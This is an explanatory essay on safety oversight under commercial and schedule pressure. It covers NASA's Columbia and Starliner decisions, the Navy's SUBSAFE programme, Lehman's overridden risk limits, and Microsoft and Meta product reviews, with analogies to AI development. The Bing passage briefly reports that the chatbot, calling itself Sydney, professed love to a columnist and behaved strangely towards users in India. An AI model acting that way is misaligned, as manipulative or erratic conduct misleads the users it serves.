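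A committee had criticised NASA's waiver system in 1988, after the loss of the shuttle Challenger. It found few consistent criteria for approving or rejecting waivers, and thought the written justifications were biased towards proving the design safe. The same programme was responsible for the launch schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and the waivers to them, so a manager who refused a waiver created a problem for their own programme.

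### The requests for pictures

The day after Columbia's launch, photo analysts saw on film that something large had hit the wing, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Their chairman asked NASA to obtain military pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Engineers from NASA and its contractors began to assess the damage with a mathematical model called Crater. The debris, a piece of foam, was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed to handle. The model predicted damage deeper than the tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because they believed it usually exaggerated. They still agreed that they needed pictures.

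Staff at NASA and one of its contractors made three requests for pictures of Columbia's wing. On the seventh day of the flight, a shuttle manager phoned the Defense Department, which began to look for suitable equipment. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, had the search stopped. Managers wanted to know who had a "mandatory" requirement for the pictures. To get them, the engineers had to show that the wing was dangerous, which they could not do without the pictures.

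The engineers also weakened their case by sending their request through an engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers thought it was desirable but not essential. Some engineers later said they had feared ridicule. Safety representatives attended the meetings but said very little, and the most senior safety official at headquarters deferred to the programme's managers. Near the end of the flight, a senior manager accepted an offer of military help, but only at a low priority, and NASA received no pictures.

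Pictures of the wing might not have saved the crew. At the investigators' request, NASA later studied whether the shuttle Atlantis could have rescued the crew or the crew could have repaired the wing in orbit. Either plan would have been risky. But managers had assumed, without studying it, that they could do nothing about a damaged wing, so looking for damage seemed pointless.

### Who paid the safety staff

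After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Its field centres kept their own safety organisations, and the shuttle programme bought safety services from them. The Columbia investigators wrote that programmes "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". One division chief at Johnson Space Center advised the shuttle programme on safety and also ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so he had to assess his own work.

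The investigators thought that safety practices on the shop floor were effective. But the arrangement could fail even if safety staff were honest and willing to speak up, because they could not do their own detailed analysis. They had to accept the programme's work or argue against people who knew more. AI safety teams that have to ask for computing power can face a similar problem. The shuttle budget had also lost 40% of its purchasing power over a decade, and the managers who needed savings also decided how much safety scrutiny to pay for.

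Recommendation R7.5-1 would have taken these decisions away from the programme. It called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would set the technical standards and have sole power to grant waivers to them. The authority would also control the hazard reports, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The shuttle programme could not then have decided in October 2002 that a lost bipod ramp was merely an "action" for another office. The authority might still have made the wrong decision, but it would not have been held responsible for delaying a space station module.

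### What the Navy changed after Thresher

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's best explanation. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. Of those tested, 14% were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of all its joints may have been. The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment and the reactor shut down, while ice probably blocked the system that should have brought the submarine to the surface.

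The Navy immediately restricted the depth of all its submarines and set up SUBSAFE within two months. According to NAVSEA, the command that oversees the design and maintenance of the Navy's ships, the Navy had no real doctrinal guide to submarine safety until then.

SUBSAFE covers only keeping water out of the submarine and recovering the submarine if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy maps every structure and component that matters for those two purposes and requires "objective quality evidence" for the work on them, such as a weld record or a pressure test, with the worker's signature. It will not certify work without that evidence, however good the work is. Any later repair to those parts needs its own records and signatures before they count as certified again. The email company needed a rule like this when it replaced its model but kept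 the old risk score.

A signed weld record can be false or become a formality, so SUBSAFE's auditors inspect a sample of the installed equipment as well as the records, and watch some of the work in progress. They audit shipyards, contractors and NAVSEA's own headquarters.

The Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, splits authority between three offices. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule and must comply with the requirements. Named experts in a separate technical authority set those requirements, approve any exceptions and answer for their decisions. A third office runs the audits. The official who certifies a submarine for sea must check that the offices agree and have discussed and resolved any dissent. The Columbia investigators found that SUBSAFE granted few waivers and was relatively immune to budget pressure.

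Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003, but it lost only USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 people on board. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification, so no certified submarine had been lost, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented.

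This record is impressive, but SUBSAFE does not explain all of it. The comparison starts with the much cruder submarines of 1915, and the Navy also improved its designs and training in many other ways. If Scorpion does not count against SUBSAFE because the cause of its loss was unrelated, any of the 16 earlier losses with unrelated causes should be excluded too. Sullivan's own office also controlled the technical requirements of the programme he was describing.

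SUBSAFE also weakened over time. In the mid-1980s, reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy created an independent safety and quality assurance office in 1985 to strengthen its checks. By then, the programme had gone 22 years without losing a certified submarine, so the regular audits, which date from 1963, may have contributed more to that early record than the later separation of offices. The audits may also explain why the Navy noticed the decline before another submarine sank.

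### How far the comparison holds

The Columbia investigators compared NASA only with organisations that had good records. They cited SUBSAFE, the Navy's nuclear reactor programme and the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time and commercial ones 14.6%, although the two groups may differ in other ways. The investigators did not look for organisations with equally independent engineers and bad records, so their comparison cannot show how much independence contributed to the good records.

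Submarines also change slowly. The manual of SUBSAFE requirements that the Navy put together in 1974 was still the basis of the programme in 2003. An engineer who inspects a pipe joint knows what pressure it has to withstand. NASA was flying what the investigators considered a developmental vehicle, and in 2002 it had no reliable measurement of what a large piece of foam would do to the wing. Demanding SUBSAFE's kind of evidence would have been hard when nobody had agreed what to measure. But NASA could have found out by testing the wing panels, as the investigators did after the accident. They wrote that in a strong safety culture, NASA's safety experts would have had the authority to run such tests earlier.

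The Navy is its own customer, which makes delays easier to accept. If it refuses to certify a submarine, it has one fewer for a while, but it doesn't lose a buyer to a competitor. A company with a rival about to launch would lose more from the same refusal. However, NASA also owned and flew its shuttles, and it still gave in to pressure from a schedule it had largely set itself.

NASA also had information about the alternative, the Navy's SUBSAFE programme. The NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) records that a joint team began work in August 2002 and that NASA's members closely examined SUBSAFE. They produced an interim report on 20 December, four weeks before Columbia's last launch.

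### What NASA did with the recommendation

Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, wrote that the investigators made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the shuttle flew again. NASA first copied the Navy's system of technical authority quite closely. It gave power over technical requirements to its chief engineer at headquarters, who delegated it to individual experts called "warrant holders", the Navy's term.

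Within about two years, NASA had moved to a different model that relied more on the field centres. Engineering, safety and medical staff there each had a line of authority separate from the programme's managers, and could take a disagreement to more senior officials. This put the power to object closer to the people who knew the hardware. But the investigators had wanted a single body funded and controlled from headquarters, and centre directors have their own reasons to please the managers of large programmes.

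According to BTW Media, an independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations. When the shuttle returned to flight in July 2005, its tank shed another large piece of foam, from a different area. NASA paused flights and redesigned the tank before launching again, which it had declined to do after a foam loss in October 2002. But after seven deaths NASA could not dismiss foam loss, so this was an easy test of the new arrangements.

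### The decision to bring Starliner home empty

NASA faced a harder test in 2024, with a different spacecraft and no recent accident. Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the International Space Station in June. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule temporarily could not move towards the station. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. After months of argument, NASA sent the capsule home without the astronauts in September, and they returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

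People who doubted that Starliner was safe had therefore influenced an important decision. NASA wanted two companies able to carry its crews, and flying the capsule home empty was a public setback for that plan. Starliner landed safely, but on the way down another thruster failed in the part of the capsule where the crew would have sat. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes the later inquiry's finding that the loss of one more thruster would have killed anyone on board. Caution was much easier for NASA than in 2003, however, because it now had another company's spacecraft to bring the crew home.

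The inquiry, which NASA published in February 2026, found that the decision was good but the process behind it was bad. Its investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers. One said that arguing for an opposing view felt like "pushing a rock uphill", and another recalled yelling in meetings. Some thought they had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The Columbia engineers had faced the same reversal of the burden of proof. SpaceQ (2026) lists further findings, including unclear decision authority and a perception that leaders at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme dismissed dissent.

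NASA's earlier decision to launch the crew looks more like its handling of the foam. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before the first of those flights had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem. In the five years before that flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date, so it rarely had a convenient time to stop and investigate. NASA acknowledged that it had let the goal of having two providers influence engineering and operational decisions.

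NASA had also bought Starliner as a service and left much of the detailed engineering to Boeing. The inquiry, as quoted in Aerospace America, criticised this "limited touch" approach for leaving NASA without enough knowledge of the system. The Navy, by contrast, writes SUBSAFE's requirements into its contracts and assigns a government supervisor to each contractor. A technical authority has little basis for refusing a waiver if the evidence belongs to a supplier and the authority has no right to see it.

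Boeing said it had made substantial progress on the technical problems and had changed its culture in line with the findings. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said that no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the technical causes and fully qualified the propulsion system. He also defended the goal of having more than one way to reach orbit, which the inquiry had identified as a reason the programme accepted too much risk.

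## Risk limits and risk officers in banks before the 2008 crisis

The effect of an independent safety authority is easier to study in banks than in the space shuttle programme, because there was only one shuttle programme and there are hundreds of banks. Banks also do similar work under similar rules, and they publish their profits and the pay of their most senior staff. By 2007 large banks commonly had limits on how much they could risk, and many had a chief risk officer. Some gave that officer far more authority than others did, and the financial crisis then hit them all at about the same time.

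Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and the bankruptcy court ordered an examination of the causes. Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, found that Lehman had sophisticated risk policies and a large risk staff, but that its managers regularly chose to disregard or overrule its risk limits and other controls.

### What Lehman's main limit measured

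Lehman had mostly bought loans and mortgages to package and sell on, which its staff called the "moving" business. In 2006 its chief executive, Richard Fuld, and other senior managers decided to go into "storage" as well, using Lehman's own money for longer-term investments in commercial property, company buyouts and private companies. These investments could earn more but would be hard to sell in a bad market.

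In March 2006, David Goldfarb, a Lehman executive responsible for both the bank's own investments and its risk, presented the plan, under which revenue would grow by 13% a year. To support that, the balance sheet, capital and "risk appetite" would each grow by 15% a year. Lehman therefore planned to raise its main risk limit as part of its growth strategy, before anyone had breached it.

Lehman's measure of risk appetite combined its potential losses from falling prices, borrowers who failed to repay and sudden events. The limit was the amount the firm could lose in a year and still make an acceptable profit. Every day, staff calculated how much of the limit each business, each division and the whole firm had used. A single business could exceed its share with the right approval, but the firm-wide limit was supposed to be the strictest. If Lehman exceeded it, a committee of the top executives,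 the chief financial officer and the chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, had to decide what to do.

One executive told Valukas that the only permissible response to a breach was to cut risk immediately. Most of the others said that senior managers could also grant a temporary exemption or raise the limit. On their account, the limit could stop a trader but not the executives who had written the growth plan. Such a limit can still be useful because it makes senior people look at a large risk before they take it, and Valukas thought this was the purpose of Lehman's limits. But Lehman had described the limits to regulators and rating agencies as a meaningful constraint.

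### From $2.3 billion to $4 billion

At the end of 2006 Lehman raised the firm-wide limit for the coming financial year from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion. Antoncic had argued for $2.6 billion or $2.7 billion, and the higher figure was apparently a compromise with other senior managers. To justify it, Lehman changed how it calculated the limit. The old method would have given a figure several hundred million dollars lower. Within a few months Lehman had exceeded the new limit.

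In May 2007 Lehman committed to buying Archstone, a large property company. Its share included $2.3 billion of bridge equity, an ownership stake that a bank hopes to resell quickly. Lehman left this stake out of its risk calculation until August. Valukas found that if managers had included it promptly, they would have seen immediately that the firm was over its limit. On 19 July, while the stake was still missing from the figures, Antoncic and a colleague assured officials from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Lehman's regulator, that risk appetite was the firm's true hard limit.

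Lehman remained over the limit for several more months after it began to count Archstone. Valukas testified to Congress that Lehman had ended the breaches by raising the limit again instead of reducing risk, and that it made no systematic effort to cut its commercial property risk until spring 2008. By December 2007, three increases in about a year had brought the limit to $4.0 billion, 74% higher than before the first increase. The bank's net assets grew by 48% between late 2006 and early 2008.

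Raising a limit can be right. A bank with more capital can survive larger losses, and even Antoncic wanted some increase for 2007. AI developers face a similar decision when a model approaches a capability threshold they wrote themselves. A useful check is whether managers would have chosen the new figure before they knew they were about to exceed the old one. Lehman's change of method in 2006 and its limit increases after Archstone make it hard to believe that its managers would have done so.

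### The limit that cost Lehman business

Lehman also had a "single transaction limit", which capped the size of any one leveraged loan (a loan to a company that already has a lot of debt, often to pay for a buyout) and how much Lehman might lose on it. The limit depended partly on Lehman's equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Lehman had less equity than its competitors, so the limit forced it to turn down some large deals and take a smaller part in others.

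This limit did bind, and in late 2006 Lehman's executives decided to stop enforcing it because the firm had missed significant opportunities as a result. Lehman had told outsiders that it would waive the limit only in "rare circumstances". Antoncic objected to the decision, and so did Alex Kirk, who was responsible for the leveraged loan business and might have been expected to welcome the change. Fuld and two other top executives, Joseph Gregory and Hugh McGee, overruled them.

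By July 2007 Lehman had committed to about 30 deals that exceeded its $250 million limit on potential losses, some by a factor of six. Staff then proposed raising the limit to $400 million, which nine of the deals would still have exceeded. On 24 of the largest deals, Lehman had promised about $10 billion more than the old rules allowed.

Each deal could look sensible by itself. Antoncic recalled telling Steven Berkenfeld, the head of the committee that reviewed the loans, that Lehman's exposure was getting too large. When he replied that he liked all the deals, she said he could like one or another, but not all of them at once. An opinion column in the Los Angeles Times, *Lehman's collapse was all its own fault*, quotes an e-mail that an executive sent after the market had frozen: "this is why one has concentration limits and overall portfolio limits".

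Lehman ended up exceeding its concentration limits by 70% for commercial property and 100% for leveraged loans. Part of the excess was involuntary, because investors stopped buying and Lehman could not sell its holdings. But concentration limits exist for this situation, and a bank already at its limit when buyers disappeared had no room left.

### What the stress tests left out

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a crisis. Lehman ran one every month, using 13 or 14 scenarios that included repeats of the 1987 stock market crash and Russia's 1998 financial crisis. When it began these tests in about 2005, it applied them only to assets it could trade easily, such as shares and bonds. It left out commercial property and private equity, which were then a small part of its business.

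Lehman did not update its stress tests when it changed its strategy. An internal audit in February 2007 advised the bank to test the main risks in its portfolio, including assets that would be hard to sell, but Lehman took no significant steps to do so until 2008. Until late 2007 the tests also omitted leveraged loans that Lehman had promised but not yet paid out, apparently by mistake. Lehman's executives were therefore expanding three lines of business without a regular estimate of what those businesses could lose in a crisis.

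In 2008, Lehman's staff finally ran experimental tests on the whole portfolio, including the property and private equity that the regular tests excluded. One test showed a possible loss of $9.4 billion, of which $7.4 billion came from the excluded assets. Another showed $13.4 billion, with $10.9 billion from those assets. The regular tests would have missed about four-fifths of the loss in each case. Staff never gave these results to senior management.

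The SEC knew about the exclusions. A committee of Lehman's board received papers that mentioned them in January 2008, but none of the directors Valukas asked could remember noticing. As with the Nimrod's open hazards, the responsible people had received a document containing the information, but it had no effect.

### How Lehman sidelined its risk officer

Antoncic lost the arguments over the firm-wide limit, the single transaction limit and how many buyout loans to make. Metrick (2019), in *The Lehman Brothers Bankruptcy B*, a Yale case study, says that Lehman also excluded risk staff from key decisions. In October 2007 it replaced Antoncic, whom Metrick calls well regarded, with someone who had no professional experience in risk management.

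Objections from inside the business also failed. Michael Gelband, who ran the fixed income division, opposed several of the loans because he thought they paid too little for the risk. Fuld told Valukas that he had seen Gelband's opposition as a squabble over profits. Gelband's division carried the loans on its balance sheet but received credit for only half the income. The investment banking division received the other half and bore none of the risk. Fuld may have been right that Gelband had an interest in the outcome, but the investment bankers had a stronger one. Lehman replaced Gelband in the first half of 2007.

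Two weeks before Lehman's bankruptcy, one employee wrote in an e-mail that the risk management function had "lacked sufficient authority within the Firm". This would be weak evidence by itself, because people in a failing company have reasons to blame someone else, but it agrees with Lehman's records for 2006 and 2007.

Valukas nevertheless found no basis for a legal claim against Lehman's officers or directors over their risk management. Delaware law protects business decisions unless they are reckless or irrational, and Lehman's risk limits were internal rules with no legal force. Fuld also had some grounds for his strategy, because Lehman had expanded successfully in earlier downturns while its rivals cut back, and government officials underestimated the crisis too. The directors knew the bank was taking more risk, and they all told Valukas they had agreed with the strategy at the time.

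### Measuring a risk officer's power

Lehman is only one bank, and others may have ignored their risk officers and survived. To find out whether risk officers generally make a difference, researchers need to compare the officers' power across many banks. They cannot sit in on the meetings, so they have to rely on what banks disclose.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, collected this information by hand for the 74 largest listed bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks) in the United States. Lehman was not a bank holding company, so it is not in the sample. The paper's Risk Management Index covers whether the bank has a chief risk officer, whether that officer is a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. It also covers the board's risk committee, including how often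 it meets and whether its members have experience of finance. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, combines these items into one number and gives more weight to those that tend to go together, so Ellul and Yerramilli did not have to choose the weights.

Suppose two banks each pay their chief executive $10 million. One pays its risk officer $4 million, a ratio of 0.4, and the other pays $1 million, a ratio of 0.1. The first bank has probably hired someone with the standing to argue with the head of trading, and that person's resignation would embarrass it more. High pay is also harder to fake than a job title, because it costs money, while any bank can name someone "chief risk officer" to satisfy a regulator.

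Pay is still an imperfect measure of a risk officer's power, because an officer whose bonus depends on the bank's profits may be well paid but reluctant to object to anything. Lehman also had several of the formal features that raise a bank's score on such an index, including a chief risk officer who sat on the committee that dealt with breaches of the firm-wide risk limit.

Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with a high index in 2006 had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. A later version of the paper, published in the Journal of Finance in 2013, extended the period to 1995–2010 (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012). Banks with a stronger index had lower tail risk the following year, measured by how far their shares fell on their worst trading days. They also earned a higher return on their assets. Banks that had scored well before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better share returns during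 it. This counters the objection Lehman's executives made to the single transaction limit, that caution costs money. Caution may well have cost money in 2006, but over the 16 years studied, banks with stronger risk management were more profitable on average.

The other main study, *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012), looks at whom the risk officer reports to. A risk officer who reports to the chief executive needs that person's support to oppose a plan the chief executive favours, while one who reports to the board can appeal to people who can overrule the chief executive. The study covered up to 372 American banks in 2007 and 2008. It measured return on equity, which is profit relative to shareholders' money, and what an investor would have earned by holding the bank's shares throughout. Banks whose risk officer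 reported directly to the board did significantly better on both measures, mostly by losing less.

Aebi and colleagues also checked features usually considered good governance, such as an independent board and a chief executive who owns shares. These mostly made no significant difference, and some were associated with worse results. One possible explanation is that independent directors wanted growth as much as the managers did. Lehman's directors told Valukas that they would have liked to hear more about significant breaches of the risk limits but would not necessarily have acted, so a reporting line to that board might have changed little.

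### Cautious banks and strong risk officers

An obvious weakness of these studies is that a bank's existing caution may lead it both to take fewer risks and to give its risk officer a senior job. The appointment would then reflect the bank's caution rather than cause it, and a reckless bank that made the same appointment would be no safer.

To try to deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for differences in size, profitability, corporate governance and the chief executive's incentives. They also used bank fixed effects, which in effect compare each bank with itself in other years. If a bank has always been cautious, that cannot explain why its risk fell after it strengthened its risk management. They also adjusted for the possibility that past risk affects the index, as it would if a bank hired a powerful risk officer after a bad loss. The result held after all these adjustments.

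A change of leadership could still produce the link between stronger risk officers and lower risk. A new, more careful chief executive might promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest loans in the same year, and someone comparing the bank before and after would credit the risk officer with the drop in risk. The bias could also run the other way. A bank that is about to expand into dangerous business has a good reason to hire a strong risk officer first, which would make the officer look less effective than he or she was.

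A law that forces banks to make these appointments partly solves the problem, because reckless banks have to comply too. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required larger banks to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer who reports to both the committee and the chief executive. But *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland that treats the law as a natural experiment, points out that banks might comply but regard the new posts as merely a nuisance, in which case the appointments would have no effect on risk. That would not show that a risk officer with real power has no effect, because a law that requires the post and its reporting line cannot make a chief executive give way in an argument. Ellul's (2015) review of the research, *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, concludes that risk management can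 restrain tail risk if it fits the bank's business model and culture.

### Vetoes and tools

Pay and reporting lines show who is likely to have influence, but not how they get it. Anette Mikes, a management researcher, studied this inside banks, and her work suggests two ways, which a bank can combine.

The first is formal authority. Its strongest form is a veto, which stops a deal from going ahead unless the risk officer signs. A veto works even when nobody likes the risk officer, and it leaves a record of who refused what. However, it usually comes late in the deal. In March 2007 Berkenfeld complained that colleagues were bringing him in at the last moment and expecting a decision on a loan within 48 hours. By then the bankers have promised the client an answer, which makes it harder to refuse. Managers may also bypass the risk officer. Another Lehman executive wrote of a history of "end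 arounds" on risk decisions.

The second route is to make something that managers want to use. In *How do risk managers become influential?*, Mikes and two colleagues report on five years of research at two British banks. Earlier researchers had concentrated on formal structures and personal connections. Mikes and her colleagues added what they call toolmaking, which means adopting tools such as risk reports and forecasts, using them and reshaping them as managers' needs change. Risk staff compete with finance, strategy and other departments for managers' attention, and a good tool helps them win it. If the head of lending plans each quarter with the risk team's forecast, the team's assumptions affect which deals the lending staff propose, and the risk officer may have less to veto.

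Risk staff who depend on managers' goodwill may leave out whatever managers do not want to see. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, another paper by Mikes, asks in its title whether chief risk officers are "compliance champions or business partners". A partner has more to lose by saying no. Mikes also distinguishes "quantitative enthusiasts", who want risk models to drive decisions, from "quantitative skeptics", who treat the numbers as a starting point for discussion. The skeptics might have been quicker to ask why a stress test did not include property.

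A well-made risk report has little influence if managers have no reason to act on it. Lehman's staff sent executives a report on risk appetite every day. In April 2007 Kentaro Umezaki, the head of strategy for fixed income, wrote to colleagues that most of the trading businesses focused on revenue and treated risk limits as secondary. He thought this was partly because senior managers had not recently told them publicly that the limits mattered.

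## Product safety reviews at Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft and Meta launch new features constantly, so they review individual products instead of relying on a single firm-wide limit like Lehman's. In a product safety review, a team describes what it wants to launch, reviewers look for ways it could harm people, and the team makes the changes they ask for. The reviewers ultimately answer to the executives who want the launch. Nobody has compared reviewers' power across technology companies the way researchers have for banks, so most of the evidence comes from leaks, lawsuits, interviews with staff and the companies' own reports.

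### The Bing test in India

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and uses OpenAI's models in its own products. The two companies created a joint Deployment Safety Board to check powerful models before release. Microsoft said in 2023 that they had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review and had established the board's processes in 2021.

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on members of the public in India without the board's approval. The search engine used an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, described the episode to Roose (2024), a New York Times columnist. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely.

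Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said that Bing had run "a small flight", or limited trial, that mixed in results from an early version of the model. He confirmed that the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand, but said the board had approved it later.

Shaw's correction establishes the order of events but not how the board reacted. Kokotajlo's information was second-hand, and he had resigned because he had lost confidence in OpenAI. Even so, approval is a much weaker safeguard when it comes after a test has started. Before then, a safety board can stop the test just by withholding approval. Afterwards, it has to get a product withdrawn, and the company has to explain why people were using it.

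Companies that run search engines often try changes on small groups of users, and Microsoft's staff may not have thought of this trial as a release, although nothing in Shaw's statements shows that they reasoned this way. A policy that covers only releases leaves a gap if a company can give the public an unreviewed model and call it a test.

The trial also produced a warning that Microsoft could have used. In February 2023, soon after Microsoft launched the new Bing, its chatbot told Roose that its name was Sydney and it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have met the same chatbot months earlier. Semafor reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had written that the company thoroughly assessed the technology before launch. Either the assessors missed the Indian complaints, or they did not think the complaints justified a delay.

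OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of releasing a chatbot based on GPT-4 too early, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that OpenAI had also advised against the Indian test itself, as Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* recounts. If that is right, Microsoft went ahead despite an objection from the other company behind the board. Microsoft operated Bing, so the board could prevent the test only if Microsoft's managers complied.

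TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the test as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, for a few days in 2023. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, also raised the test in a letter to Altman, so both times he had to answer for a test that Microsoft had run.

### The closing of the Ethics and Society team

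Microsoft also had staff whose job was to help product teams apply its principles for responsible AI. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (2023), for the newsletter Platformer, that one such group, the Ethics and Society team, had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022 and closed it in March 2023.

At a meeting about the 2022 cuts, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told staff that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were applying very high pressure to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused. He said the work would move closer to the product teams.

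Before it closed, the team warned that Bing Image Creator, which generates images from text, could imitate living artists and damage their livelihoods. It suggested blocking requests that used their names. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did not do this before it began testing the tool in several countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true, because Microsoft may have changed the tool in some other way. The team could recommend changes but could not hold back the product until Microsoft made them.

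Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across the company. Reviewers who move into product teams hear about a design while it is still easy to change. But they may then depend for their jobs on the manager whose launch they are reviewing, as NASA's safety staff did. In July 2023, Microsoft (2023) promised that experts independent of the product team would test high-risk systems before deployment. This partly restored the separation, at least for testing.

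### What Microsoft counts

Microsoft sends its most consequential products to a programme called Sensitive Uses. A product qualifies if its use or foreseeable misuse could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the programme handled more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, about a quarter of all cases since 2019. More than 30% of the year's cases involved AI that can take actions for its user. Over the same period, Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, about ten every working day.

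The report's chapter on these reviews does not say how many cases reviewers refused, delayed or sent back for changes. The totals therefore measure how much safety work Microsoft did, not how often that work affected a decision. Outsiders could judge much better whether the reviews mattered if Microsoft disclosed how many of the 2,500 cases had required major changes.

The report does describe changes to particular products. Testers found that an image model in development sometimes added children to a scene when the user had not asked for them. The team made the safety filter more sensitive and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. Copilot Cowork, an assistant that can send emails and manage calendars, needs the user's explicit approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. The email company in the earlier example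 dropped a similar control because it slowed replies. Microsoft also limited the first release of Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, to selected adults in the United States.

These measures made the products slower, stricter or available to fewer people, so they are better evidence than the totals. But Microsoft chose the examples, and every product in its case studies launched. In 2019 Smith said the company had refused on ethical grounds to supply facial recognition to a Californian police force that wanted it for officers' cars and body cameras. A recent refusal, described in as much detail as the case studies, would show more about the reviewers' power than another launch.

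Some of Microsoft's rules do require work to stop. Microsoft cannot use another company's AI application if the use falls into a restricted category. The team behind a customer service agent on Microsoft's websites stops a deployment if the agent fails its quality tests. Because these rules are written in advance, they are harder to argue with under deadline pressure than a reviewer's opinion.

Smith and Scott jointly lead a Responsible AI Council that provides senior oversight. They have far more power to stop a product than the Ethics and Society team had. But Scott was one of the two executives whose demand for speed Montgomery cited in 2022, so delaying a product may require him to act against his own commercial goals.

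To handle the volume of reviews, Microsoft asks employees a few factual questions about each generative AI product, and software then selects the requirements that apply. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to this process, which matter because a team that describes its product wrongly may receive, and fully meet, the wrong requirements. Meta has gone further with a similar system, and its reviews have a legal basis that most of Microsoft's lack.

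### Meta's privacy reviews

In 2019 Facebook, as Meta was then called, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had misled users about their control over their personal data. The settlement also required Facebook to carry out a privacy review of every new or modified product before launch and to document its decisions. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify compliance every quarter and faced personal penalties for certifying falsely. An independent assessor would examine the privacy programme every two years.

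Ha (2025), in *Meta plans to automate many of its product risk assessments*, traces the reviews to the company's 2012 agreement with the FTC, which required a general privacy programme. After charges that Facebook had broken that agreement, the 2019 settlement added the duty to review each product change.

Under the settlement, skipping a review would breach a government order, which is not true of reviews held under a voluntary policy. The settlement did not require the reviews to reach a particular conclusion. Rohit Chopra, one of two commissioners who voted against it, objected that it made no meaningful change to Facebook's structure or financial incentives. In his view, the company could record its reasons, launch the product anyway and still comply fully.

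The FTC later decided that the settlement was too weak. In May 2023 it alleged that Meta had failed to comply fully and proposed stricter terms. These would have barred Meta from launching any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps. An outsider could then have stopped launches across the whole company, but not the launch of a single dangerous feature. Meta called the proposal a political stunt and challenged it in court.

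Shareholders also sued Meta's directors for failing to make the company obey the 2012 agreement. The parties settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial, so the court never ruled on how closely the directors should have supervised compliance.

### "Instant decisions"

For years, people did almost all of Meta's reviews of privacy and other social harms. In May 2025 NPR, the American public radio network, obtained internal documents about a plan to automate up to 90% of them. The reviews check whether a change could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading or toxic content, according to Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025). Meta announced the plan to staff in March and began introducing it in April and May, according to heise online's *Internal documents*.

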